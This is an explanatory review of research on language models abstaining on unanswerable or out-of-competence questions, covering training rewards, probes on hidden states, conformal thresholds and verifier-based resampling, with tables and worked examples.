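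In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave two reasoning models mathematics, science, history and medical questions, some of which lacked essential information. A language model then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the missing information and whether the final answer abstained.

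The researchers also tried two remedies. The first prompted the model to check for missing information before solving the problem. The second, Judge-Then-Solve, trained the model to write a verdict on whether the question was answerable and to stop immediately if it was not.

| Model and method | Mentioned the gap | Abstained | Tokens per unanswerable question | Right answers, answerable questions |
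|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, unchanged | 45.3% | 18.6% | 2,606 | 91.8% |
| With the prompt | 56.5% | 52.7% | 715 | 89.1% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 349 | 86.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking, unchanged | 52.9% | 21.1% | 2,839 | 97.5% |
| With the prompt | 72.8% | 65.8% | 960 | 94.0% |
| With Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 343 | 93.4% |

Out of 100 unanswerable questions, the unchanged R1 model abstained on about 19, mentioned the gap in the question but still answered on about 27, and never mentioned it on about 55. If the model had abstained whenever it mentioned a gap, it would have avoided only about a third of its errors. Judge-Then-Solve helped the R1 model find more gaps and act on them. Qwen3 found no more gaps with Judge-Then-Solve than with the prompt, but it acted on nearly all of the ones it found.

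Both remedies used far less computation and made far fewer errors on unanswerable questions, but they also gave fewer right answers on answerable ones. With Judge-Then-Solve, Qwen3 abstained on 5.3% of the answerable questions, while its wrong answers on them fell from 2.5% to 1.3%. With a penalty of 4 units per wrong answer, its score on these questions alone rises slightly, from 87.5 to 88.2 per 100 questions. With a penalty of 1 unit, the score falls from 95.0 to 92.1.

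Kirichenko and colleagues also found that models abstained more when a prompt told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient and to ask for clarification if a question was vague or rested on a mistake. This was true of both ordinary and reasoning models, and needless abstentions did not increase much. The researchers doubt that a prompt can correct the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty, but it is an easy improvement for an operator who can't retrain the model.

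### The hallucination tax

Reinforcement finetuning is a common way to train reasoning models. The model attempts many problems, and a program rewards it when the final answer is right. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested how this training affects a model's tendency to decline to answer. They trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, all of which had solutions.

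In training, a right answer earned 1 point and anything else, including "I don't know", earned 0. Most benchmarks also give no credit for abstaining. After training, all four models abstained less on unanswerable questions, a loss that Shi and colleagues call the hallucination tax. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on word problems fell from 30% to 8%.

In one of their examples, a missing fact leads a model to make a confident error. Someone writes consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem says the integers start at 1, which makes the erased number 7. Without that detail, the question has more than one answer. For instance, if the integers run from 27 to 44, erasing 37 gives the same average. The model with standard training assumed there were 18 integers, worked through the algebra correctly and answered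 37.

To reduce the tax, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for abstaining on them. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these versions by deleting key information, making it vague or introducing a contradiction. The table compares standard training with training on this mix.

| Model | Abstained, unanswerable word problems | Abstained, unanswerable factual questions | Right answers, school mathematics |
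|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

The remedy worked well for the three larger models. The smallest needed a higher share of unanswerable problems, abstaining reliably only once it reached 30%. Accuracy fell more on some harder problems. On a set from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, it fell by 7 to 10 percentage points for the three Qwen models, though the set has only 40 problems.

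Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to use computation at answer time to recognise the limits of their knowledge. Their improvement on factual questions, which were not in the training data, partly supports this. But the factual test contained only unanswerable questions, and all the answerable questions were mathematical, so a model that abstained on nearly every factual question would also have scored close to 99%. The training data may have encouraged some needless abstention, because about 13% of the o3-mini rewrites the researchers checked were not properly unanswerable.

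Rewards alone may not explain the 24-point fall in AbstentionBench. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested Tülu, a family of models whose developers published a version after each stage of training. The stage that rewards right answers lowered the average abstention rate by only 1 percentage point in the 70-billion-parameter model and 2 in the 8-billion-parameter one. An earlier stage, in which the models learned from example answers, sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing context, possibly because the examples included few such questions. DeepSeek R1 Distill also learned mainly from examples, by imitating a larger model's reasoning. The common cause, whether a model learns from rewards or from examples, is probably training material in which nearly every question has an answer.

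### Rewarding an early stop

Tsvilodub and colleagues found that reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, with some evidence that they wrote more (an estimated probability of 85%). If the models stopped when they noticed a gap, they should have written less on the unanswerable questions. In a small study, 83 people took about as long on both kinds of question, but they recognised the unanswerable ones more reliably than the models did.

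The researchers then split each model's reasoning into sentences and had another model find the first one that mentioned missing information. That sentence came within roughly the first quarter of the reasoning. The reasoning after it may still have been useful, since the first mention could be a passing doubt that needed checking. A sentence also counted as a mention if it noted the gap and immediately proposed an assumption to fill it.

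To encourage models to stop sooner, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained four small reasoning models with this reward:

reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × a − 0.5 × (n − k) / n.

Here a is 1 if the model answers correctly or abstains when it should, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has n sentences, and sentence k is the first to mention missing information. If no sentence mentions it, the last term is zero.

Suppose a model first mentions the missing number in sentence 10. If it abstains after 40 sentences, its reward is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. If it abstains after 12, its reward is 0.917. If it invents the number and answers after 40, its reward is 0.125. A correct outcome always earns more than 0.5 and a wrong one earns at most 0.5, so a model cannot increase its reward by giving a shorter but wrong answer.

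Reasoning became 44% shorter on average, falling from 1,261 to 591 tokens on unanswerable questions and from 1,055 to 689 on answerable ones. The abstract reports a 14.7% average gain in abstention performance, while the main text reports that the share of unanswerable questions on which the models abstained rose by 17.5 percentage points. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 3 points.

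However, the early-stop reward was not the most effective way to increase abstention. The researchers also tried a reward based only on the outcome and another that added a length penalty. The table shows results for the models with about 4 billion parameters on AbstentionBench questions, excluding those that were subjective or had false premises.

| Training | Abstained, unanswerable questions | Right answers, answerable questions |
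|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 72% |
| Early-stop reward | 77% | 72% |
| Outcome only | 85% | 69% |
| Outcome and length penalty | 84% | 64% |

Rewarding the outcome alone increased abstention by twice as much as the early-stop reward did. Yet it hardly shortened the reasoning, which still averaged 1,170 tokens on unanswerable questions across all the tests. A model can therefore reason at length and still abstain often. Abstention seems to depend mainly on whether training rewards it, and the main advantages of stopping early are that it uses less computation and loses fewer correct answers.

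These gains may not carry over fully to other questions, because about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable and they came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tried, on one model, the method from *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), which uses the model's internal state to determine when to stop. It did not increase abstention.

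### Psychiatric notes with too little information

Medical records offer a more realistic test, because doctors must often decide whether they know enough to make a diagnosis. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) introduces Safe-Psych, a benchmark built using 1,048 anonymised notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Each note has up to five sections, such as the patient's symptoms, psychiatric history and examination results. The model sees the sections one at a time, and after each it can diagnose the patient, ask for more information or abstain. Psychiatrists decided which notes contained enough information for a diagnosis.

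The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning off and with reasoning budgets of 128 and 2,048 tokens. They instructed it to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient. It still gave a diagnosis for 24.2%, 18.9% and 23.2%, respectively, of the notes with too little information. These percentages match 23, 18 and 22 notes out of 95, so the apparent improvement at 128 tokens is a difference of five notes and could be due to chance.

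At every budget, Gemini also abstained on roughly 71% of the notes that did contain enough information. If it had abstained on 71% of all notes at random, it would have diagnosed 29% of the insufficient ones. The actual shares were only slightly lower, so its abstentions had little to do with whether the information was sufficient. Larger budgets improved the accuracy of the diagnoses it gave more than its judgement of when to give one.

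### From 2025 models to newer ones

Most of these results come from models that are now old or small. The reasoning models in AbstentionBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and the hallucination tax experiment used models with at most 8 billion parameters. A larger model won't necessarily do better, because size made almost no difference within the Llama family. But newer models also differ in their training, which seems to matter more than size.

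Safe-Psych provides some evidence on models from 2026. With the complete note and permission to abstain, GPT-5.4 diagnosed 70% of the cases with too little information and needlessly abstained on 14% of the others. Mistral 3.1 was nearly as accurate when it gave a diagnosis, but it abstained more often. It diagnosed 24% of the cases with too little information and needlessly abstained on 58% of the others. When the notes appeared section by section, Claude Opus 4.6 also frequently diagnosed cases that lacked enough information.

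Newer models can therefore still answer when they should abstain. The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because the psychiatrists agreed only moderately, after allowing for chance, on which notes were sufficient. Presacan and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 and Claude at their default settings, so the results do not show whether more reasoning would have helped or harmed their performance.

The effect of training is the finding most likely to hold for new models, because rewarding only definite answers encourages any model to guess. Developers can change those rewards, and the experiments suggest that including a modest share of unanswerable problems in training can be enough to reduce guessing. GPT-5-mini already declines far more of SimpleQA's factual questions than o4-mini, a model from the same company. The size of the 2025 effects is therefore a poor guide to how a particular new model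 will behave.

Better scores on AbstentionBench would not settle the matter either. Its questions are all public, and Kirichenko and colleagues warn that they may enter the training data of later models. A model could then learn to abstain on those questions but still invent the missing detail in new ones.

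## Checking whether a question is within the model's knowledge

A system can also use a boundary check, which tests the question before the system releases an answer. One of the simplest is to ask the model whether the subject of the question exists. Results from *PhantomBench*, a test with 62,411 plausible but nonexistent terms and names, suggest this could prevent many errors.

### Asking whether something exists

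The researchers invented terms by replacing parts of real ones, turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They invented names by joining common patterns to other words, such as "Methods in Intelligent Human" for a supposed conference. They then discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. An invented concept has no true description, so any reply that treats it as real counts as an error.

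Six core models with 7 to 12 billion parameters treated the concepts as real in 33.4% of cases when asked what the concepts meant, but in 16.2% when asked whether they existed. A question about meaning presupposes that the concept exists, and the models often answered as if it did. In a smaller test on invented terms, Gemini 3.6 Flash made errors on 41.6% of the questions about meaning and 6.3% of those about existence.

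A system could therefore ask the model whether the concept exists and continue only if the answer is yes. For the six core models, at most 16.2% of the invented concepts would pass this check. The first reply can be one word, so the compute multiple would be only slightly above 1 for a model that doesn't reason before replying.

However, the researchers did not test this two-step procedure, and it would also have to let real concepts through. The three models that abstained most often on invented concepts (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B) also tended to abstain more often on common real ones, so some of their success may come from a general tendency to abstain. Across models and question types, abstention on invented concepts correlated strongly with abstention on rare real ones (0.78, against 0.31 for common ones). A quick yes-or-no check could block many rare subjects, including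 some the model could recall if it reasoned first.

The check would also help some models much more than others. Gemma 3 12B classified 47.5% of a sample of invented names as real. Llama 3.1 8B accepted invented terms more often when asked whether they existed (14.3%) than when asked when they originated (0.9%). A correct "yes" also does not mean that the model can answer the question that follows, since a model may correctly confirm that a person exists and still invent a birthday.

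The results on reasoning effort are mixed. When asked what invented terms meant, the two reasoning models in the test, gpt-oss-20b and a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1, described the terms as real more often than most of the core models did. gpt-oss-20b made fewer errors at medium effort than at low, but many of its medium-effort attempts did not finish.

| gpt-oss-20b, question about an invented term | Errors at low effort | Errors at medium effort | Medium-effort attempts that finished |
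|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 4.1% | 2.4% | 97.9% |
| What does it mean? | 54.8% | 41.0% | 80.5% |
| When did it originate? | 55.0% | 30.5% | 51.0% |
| Where did it originate? | 72.7% | 43.9% | 24.5% |

The error rates exclude attempts that ran out of tokens, which were rare at low effort. If every unfinished attempt at medium effort had ended in an error, the error rate would be 52.5% for questions about meaning, still slightly below the low-effort rate, and 86% for questions about place, well above the low-effort rate. The researchers reported no error rates at high effort because so few attempts finished.

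### Reading the model's internal state

Another kind of check uses signals inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer of its network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A linear probe is a small classifier that turns these numbers into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))).

Here h is the hidden state, w contains one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. If w · h + b is 2, p is 0.88, and if it is −2, p is 0.12. To train a probe, developers run the model on many questions, save the hidden states, label each example (for instance as "answered wrongly" or "answered correctly") and fit w and b to the labels. This does not change the model. The model computes h anyway when a user asks a question, so the probe adds almost no computation to a single pass.

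Labelling answers as right or wrong requires an answer key. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) instead used semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. They sampled ten answers to each training question, labelled the entropy as high or low, and trained a probe to predict the label from a single hidden state. Only building the probe requires repeated sampling, so the compute multiple afterwards is about 1, compared with about 11 for semantic entropy itself. A probe can also use the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model has written anything, so a system could decline without generating an answer.

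One experiment suggests that the probe detects real changes in uncertainty. When Kossen and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B passages containing the answers to trivia questions, its accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimate also fell, although the probe had been trained only on questions without passages. However, probes can also rely on a question's format. Their very high scores on one set of biomedical questions probably came partly from recognising yes-or-no questions, which allow few different answers.

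On question sets like those they were trained on, these probes predicted errors about as well as probes trained on right-or-wrong labels. On new question sets, their average AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher, depending on the model and the length of the answers. They still did worse than methods that sample ten answers. These error-detection comparisons used hidden states from near the end of a finished answer. Probes that used only the question predicted semantic entropy almost as well, but that does not show how well they predict errors.

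A probe trained to predict semantic entropy will also tend to miss errors that a model repeats every time. Training the probe on right-or-wrong labels instead may not fix this. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a wrong answer based on familiar associations could look much like a right one to the probe.

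### Subjects the probe has not seen

An operator can't train a probe on every subject users will ask about, so the probe's performance on new subjects matters most. Changing only the prompt seems to reduce performance only slightly. *HACK* (2025) reports that probes lost less than 5% of their performance when the researchers changed the setting that provoked the errors.

Transferring to new question sets is harder. The best result comes from *ICR Probe* (2025), whose probe follows how hidden states change from layer to layer. Its AUROC was at least 0.66 on every question set absent from its training, and it outperformed semantic entropy probes. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tested a new probe and an ordinary linear one on Qwen3 models, training on two question sets and testing on a third. Neither transferred reliably, probably because the sets differed in answer format and the kind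 of errors. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that every detector it examined did no better than chance outside its training data. The researchers say some detectors might transfer between particular datasets or work for a narrower definition of hallucination, which could explain the better results elsewhere.

Even an AUROC of 0.66 has limited use. Under the same bell-curve assumption as for semantic entropy, a threshold that blocks 5% of right answers catches only about 14% of errors. With a penalty of 4 units for each wrong answer, the check is worthwhile only if more than about 8% of questions lie outside the model's competence, compared with 1.75% for the check in the first example. A probe's good score on the kind of question it was trained on therefore does not reliably predict how much it will help on other kinds.

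### Monitoring the reasoning

A probe can also monitor a model while it reasons, as in the two-stage method that Liu, Liu and colleagues developed in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*. They trained probes on 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable mathematics problems, using hidden states from throughout the reasoning. The system averages the probe's estimates over the tokens so far and checks the average at the end of each segment, such as when the model writes "wait". If the average exceeds a threshold, the system inserts a warning that information may be missing and an instruction to say "I don't know" instead of guessing. It also cuts the reasoning short.

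The table shows the results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable competition problems. In many attempts without the method, the model neither answered nor abstained because it was still reasoning when it reached the 10,000-token limit.

| Model | Abstained, unanswerable | Invented an answer, unanswerable | Never finished, unanswerable | Right answers, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% → 61% | 28% → 16% | 55% → 23% | 62% → 61% |
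| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% → 74% | 25% → 15% | 54% → 11% | 70% → 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% → 74% | 25% → 16% | 38% → 10% | 70% → 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% → 75% | 17% → 12% | 36% → 12% | 61% → 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% → 78% | 18% → 10% | 28% → 12% | 67% → 65% |

On average, abstention rose by 37 percentage points, but confident errors fell by only 9. Most of the new abstentions replaced attempts that would never have finished. These abstentions save computation and give the user a clear reply, but do not prevent errors.

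The method uses less compute than running the model without it. The average number of reasoning tokens fell by 43% on the unanswerable problems (a compute multiple of 0.57) and by 7% on the answerable ones (0.93). The share of right answers fell by 1.4 percentage points on average. With a penalty of 4 units, the method has a net benefit if more than about 4% of questions are unanswerable, assuming that the lost right answers became abstentions or unfinished attempts. If they became wrong answers, the share of unanswerable questions must exceed about 16%.

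The inserted instruction is essential. When Liu and colleagues cut the reasoning short without it, all five models invented more answers on these problems than with no intervention. For Qwen3-8B, the share of invented answers rose from 17% to 30%.

The probes also worked on a second set of problems they were not trained on, with an AUROC between 0.87 and 0.97, and the share of invented answers again fell for all five models. But both sets are mathematics problems, and the researchers used a different threshold for each. The result is little evidence that the method would work on, for example, a medical question with a missing detail, and the method did not help in Tsvilodub and colleagues' trial.

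### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Each of these checks produces a score, and the operator has to decide how low the score can be before the system abstains. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) sets this threshold with a statistical guarantee. Its score is the number of other sampled answers that agree with the chosen one, but the procedure also works with a probe's score.

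The operator first collects n calibration questions with known answers and chooses the largest acceptable wrong-answer share, α. The system then uses the lowest threshold for which

(wrong answers given + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 999 calibration questions and α = 5%, the model may give at most 49 wrong answers. Suppose it would give 71 with a threshold of six agreeing answers, 58 with seven and 45 with eight. It then sets the threshold at eight. The extra 1 in the formula allows for a wrong answer to the next question. If that question comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000. The model can answer at most 50 of them wrongly, so the chance that it answers the new one wrongly is at most 5%.

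The formula limits the wrong-answer share, so a system that answers 10 questions out of 100 and gets five of them wrong meets a limit of 5%, even though its error rate when answering is 50%. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) aims to limit the error rate when answering instead. The formula's basic guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can produce a threshold that is too low. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give versions that hold with high probability, but these have a looser limit or require more abstention.

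A poor score makes the system abstain more, though the guarantee still holds. Suppose a model repeats the same wrong answer in every sample on 6% of the calibration questions. No threshold based on agreement can separate these errors from unanimous right answers, so the system can meet a 5% error limit only by declining every question.

In tests with Gemini Pro, the method kept wrong answers within the chosen limits. It abstained less often than methods based on token probabilities when answers were long, and about as often when they were short. With ten samples, the compute multiple is at least ten, and comparing every pair of answers takes up to 45 more calls to the model. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that some services already generate several answers to each question, and they describe ways to compare answers with less computation. Using a probe's score would reduce the multiple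 to about 1.

### When new questions differ from the calibration set

The guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration questions and the new one is equally likely. This fails if users start asking about different subjects. Suppose 90% of the calibration questions concern familiar subjects and 10% obscure ones, and at the chosen threshold the system wrongly answers 3% of the familiar questions and 23% of the obscure ones. The overall share of questions answered wrongly is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 23% = 5%, as guaranteed. If half of the new questions are obscure, the share rises to 13% with the same model and threshold.

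The guarantee covers the average question, so users who ask only about obscure subjects get wrong answers 23% of the time even if the overall mix of questions stays the same. The guarantee is therefore weakest on questions beyond the model's competence that the calibration set rarely or never contains, where a boundary check is most needed.

The guarantee can fail even if the questions stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, studied a related method that returns a set of options, which is meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. They ran eight small models on MMLU-Pro's multiple-choice questions, with compressed parameters and a low temperature. When they calibrated the method under these same settings, the sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time. When they calibrated it under other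 compression and temperature settings, the average fell to 63.9%, and the worst result was 50.8%.

Some other changes of setting did little harm or made the sets too cautious, so an operator can't correct for the problem with a fixed margin. Doula and Mühlhäuser describe a safer procedure, which is to calibrate under every setting that might be used and keep the most cautious threshold. They did not vary the reasoning budget. But R1-32B's confidence in its right answers rose with its budget in the mathematics experiment, so a new budget probably needs a new threshold too.

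Another approach is to adjust the threshold as feedback arrives. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) tests conformal methods on streams of 30,000 questions that switch between search queries and trivia, using GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1. This approach needs someone to report whether the answers were right, and it can adjust to a new kind of question only after some questions of that kind have arrived.

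### Unfamiliar questions and wrong answers

If unfamiliar questions cause the confident errors, a system could try to detect such questions and abstain. But a model may answer some unfamiliar questions correctly and some familiar ones wrongly. For example, an image classifier trained on sharp photographs may still recognise a cat in a blurred one, and may mislabel a sharp photograph of a cat and a dog even though nothing about the picture is unfamiliar.

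Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that the usual methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs do not distinguish unfamiliarity from other properties. One family of methods measures how far an input's hidden state lies from those of the training data. This fails if the classifier never learned the features that would set the new input apart. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed to tell cats from dogs, and a distance-based detector separated the dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537.

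Another family of methods uses uncertainty about the label as a sign that an image is unfamiliar. But familiar images that show several objects also produce high uncertainty, and an unfamiliar image can produce a confident wrong label. Across 14 image classifiers, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average.

In an example with text, a language model had learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Detectors set to accept 95% of familiar examples also accepted more than 95% of the examples from a second dataset and more than 92% from a third, which is about what random choice would achieve. But the second dataset uses the same task and labels as the training data, so the model may well have answered many of its examples correctly, in which case accepting them does little harm.

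Li and colleagues also tested common remedies, and found that adding an "anything else" category helped only if its training examples resembled the later unfamiliar images. A classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else", put bottles and cans in that category but not hamsters and mice. Training a classifier to be uncertain about images outside its categories reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers, but the probes for language models also depend on training examples that resemble future inputs. An operator who wants fewer confident errors should therefore judge a check by the errors it catches rather than by how well it recognises new kinds of input.

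### How many right answers to give up

At any threshold, a check that stops wrong answers also blocks some right ones. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (Zhang, 2026) measured this trade-off with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about images. Every question was multiple choice and included "none of the above" as an option. A question was unanswerable if the right option was missing, the options did not fit the question, or the image did not match the question.

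Zhang trained a linear probe on the scores the model gives to every possible first token of its answer. If the probe's score is below a threshold, the system replaces the answer with "none of the above". The check needs no extra passes through the model. Zhang limited how many right answers are lost, whereas conformal abstention limits wrong answers. A budget of 0.5% means that, on a separate calibration set, the check may block right answers to at most 0.5% of the answerable questions. The table gives results for 5,626 answerable and 5,052 unanswerable test questions.

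| Budget for lost right answers | Correct abstentions, unanswerable questions | Right answers lost | Actual loss, share of answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 54.6% | 0 | 0% |
| 0% | 61.9% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.25% | 71.8% | 5 | 0.09% |
| 0.5% | 74.1% | 8 | 0.14% |
| 1% | 82.9% | 70 | 1.24% |
| No budget (probe's default threshold) | 92.2% | 298 | 5.30% |

The first gains in correct abstentions lose almost no right answers, but later gains lose more and more. Raising the budget from 0.5% to 1% adds about 450 correct abstentions and loses 62 right answers. Going from 1% to the default threshold adds about 470 and loses another 228. With a penalty of 4 units for each wrong answer, the step to 1% is worthwhile if more than about 3% of questions are unanswerable, and the step to the default threshold is worthwhile if more than about 10% are. Almost half the questions in this test were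 unanswerable, so both steps are worthwhile here at that penalty.

The budget is a target and not a guarantee. The actual loss exceeded the 1% budget and was well below the 0.5% budget. Only the budget of zero comes with a statistical limit, which again assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images.

Zhang also froze the model and the thresholds and tried them on science diagrams from another source. The 0.5% threshold kept all 836 right answers, and correct abstention rose from 21.7% to 66.1%. This is better evidence of transfer than exists for most language-model probes, but the diagram questions had the same three kinds of flaw as the training questions. The check also led to abstention on 86.5% of the questions whose options did not fit but only 33.7% of those with the wrong image.

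## Having a separate verifier judge the answer

A separate verifier has more information than a boundary check because it receives the proposed answer, which it can test by running code, repeating a calculation or following a proof step by step. If the verifier rejects the answer, the model can try again instead of abstaining. Retrying can produce more right answers, but it can also increase the number of confident errors on questions outside the model's competence.

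### Sampling until a verifier accepts

The model proposes an answer, and the system releases it if the verifier accepts it. Otherwise the model tries again, and the system abstains only when it reaches a limit on the number of attempts. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, call this resampling. It is appealing because a weak model could in principle solve a hard problem by trying often enough, as long as the verifier recognises the right answer.

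A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. Rejecting a right answer usually costs only another attempt, while accepting a wrong one releases a confident error. Let p be the chance that one attempt is right, s the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = p × s / [p × s + (1 − p) × f].

Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, and that its mistakes on different attempts are independent.

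| Chance that one attempt is right | Accepted answers that are right | Average attempts until the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 89% | 3.1 |
| 1% | 16% | 17 |
| 0% | 0% | 20 |

The verifier is the same in every row. When it accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right rise by a factor of 95/5, or 19. Odds of 3 to 7 become 57 to 7, but odds of 1 to 99 become only 19 to 99.

The formula does not include the number of attempts. On any one question, more attempts make the system more likely to answer, but they don't make its answer more likely to be right. If the model is never right, the chance that the system releases a wrong answer within k attempts is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 5% with one attempt, 64% with 20 and over 99% with 100.

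### How many attempts to allow

An operator doesn't know p for each question, so they have to set one limit for all of them. Suppose each attempt is right 90% of the time on 800 of 1,000 questions and never right on the other 200. With the same verifier and a penalty of 4 units for each wrong answer, the results are as follows.

| Attempts allowed | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score | Average attempts used |
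|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, no verifier | 720 | 280 | 0 | −400 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 684 | 14 | 302 | 628 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 780 | 24 | 196 | 684 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 793 | 33 | 174 | 661 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 795 | 133 | 72 | 263 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 795 | 204 | 1 | −19 | 4.9 |

The best limit is two attempts, even with unlimited computation. The verifier rejects the first answer to 302 questions, 190 of which the model can never answer. A second attempt at the 302 adds about 96 right answers and 10 wrong ones. By then the verifier has accepted answers to nearly all the questions the model can answer, so a third attempt adds about 13 right answers and 9 wrong ones, which is a net loss at this penalty.

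Every extra attempt also uses more computation on the questions it helps least. With a limit of 20, about 73% of all attempts go to the 200 impossible questions.

For a single question, another attempt is worthwhile only if an accepted answer would be reliable enough to release. With this verifier, p must be above L / (19 + L), where L is the penalty. This threshold is 5% for a penalty of 1, about 17% for a penalty of 4 and about 51% for a penalty of 20.

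### Programs that pass incomplete tests

Stroebl and colleagues measured the same effect in computer programs. A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A set of unit tests can therefore act as a verifier, but it misses any mistake that its inputs don't expose. The researchers used two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, which have only a few tests per task, and their extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which have many more. They accepted a program if it passed the original tests and counted it as correct if it passed the extended ones.

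One task asks for a program that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's solution also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests, which contained only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones. Other accepted programs mishandled an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The researchers tested GPT-4o and models from the Llama 3.1, Code Llama and Cohere Command families. They collected at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong, and the relationship was nearly linear across model families. Many of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. With the invented verifier, for example, a model that is right 30% of the time can reach at most 89% by resampling, so it can never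 match a model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt.

Stroebl and colleagues suggest that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. This may be true, but the pattern could arise without it. Even if the tests accepted 5% of every model's wrong programs, a larger share of a weaker model's accepted programs would be wrong, because more of its programs are wrong to begin with. The pattern came mostly from tasks with poor tests, which fits either explanation.

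They then gave each right program a value of 1 and each accepted wrong program a penalty (L in the examples above) of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They tried every limit up to 200 attempts and averaged the results over 1,000 random orderings of the recorded programs. At a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was not to use the model at all. These results include no penalty for computation.

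The share of wrong programs among those accepted also rose with the number of attempts. Most tasks were either easy or very hard for a given model, so later attempts went mainly to tasks it could rarely solve, as in the invented example. The rise was steep for Llama 3.1 70B and much more gradual for the Code Llama and Command models, which could therefore benefit from many more attempts when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain this difference.

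These models are now old, and better ones would solve more of the tasks on the first attempt. But the limit still applies to any model on tasks it rarely solves, as long as the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers. How soon it matters depends on the verifier. People wrote the tests used here, which had the advantage of never rejecting a correct program. An operator seldom has tests ready for a new task, so a language model would have to write them. Stroebl and colleagues did not study model-written tests, but they expected that such tests could reject correct programs and make the problem worse.

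### Language models as verifiers

Most answers can't be checked by running tests, so people often use a second language model to judge whether an answer is right. The worked example relies on the assumption that the verifier accepts wrong answers at a fixed, low rate. That assumption is doubtful if both models were trained on similar text, because the verifier may have learned the same falsehood.

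*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option in a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. With four options, two models that choose among the three wrong ones at random will agree a third of the time. But the study found that models' errors are correlated, and substantially more so when both models are accurate, come from the same developer, or share an architecture. Other ways of measuring agreement gave similar results.

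The finding implies that an accurate verifier's remaining errors are more likely to match those of another accurate model. This favours choosing a verifier from a different developer, but not a weaker one, since a weaker verifier makes more errors of its own. Shared training is one possible cause of the matching errors. Another is that some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, and better models may choose them for that reason.

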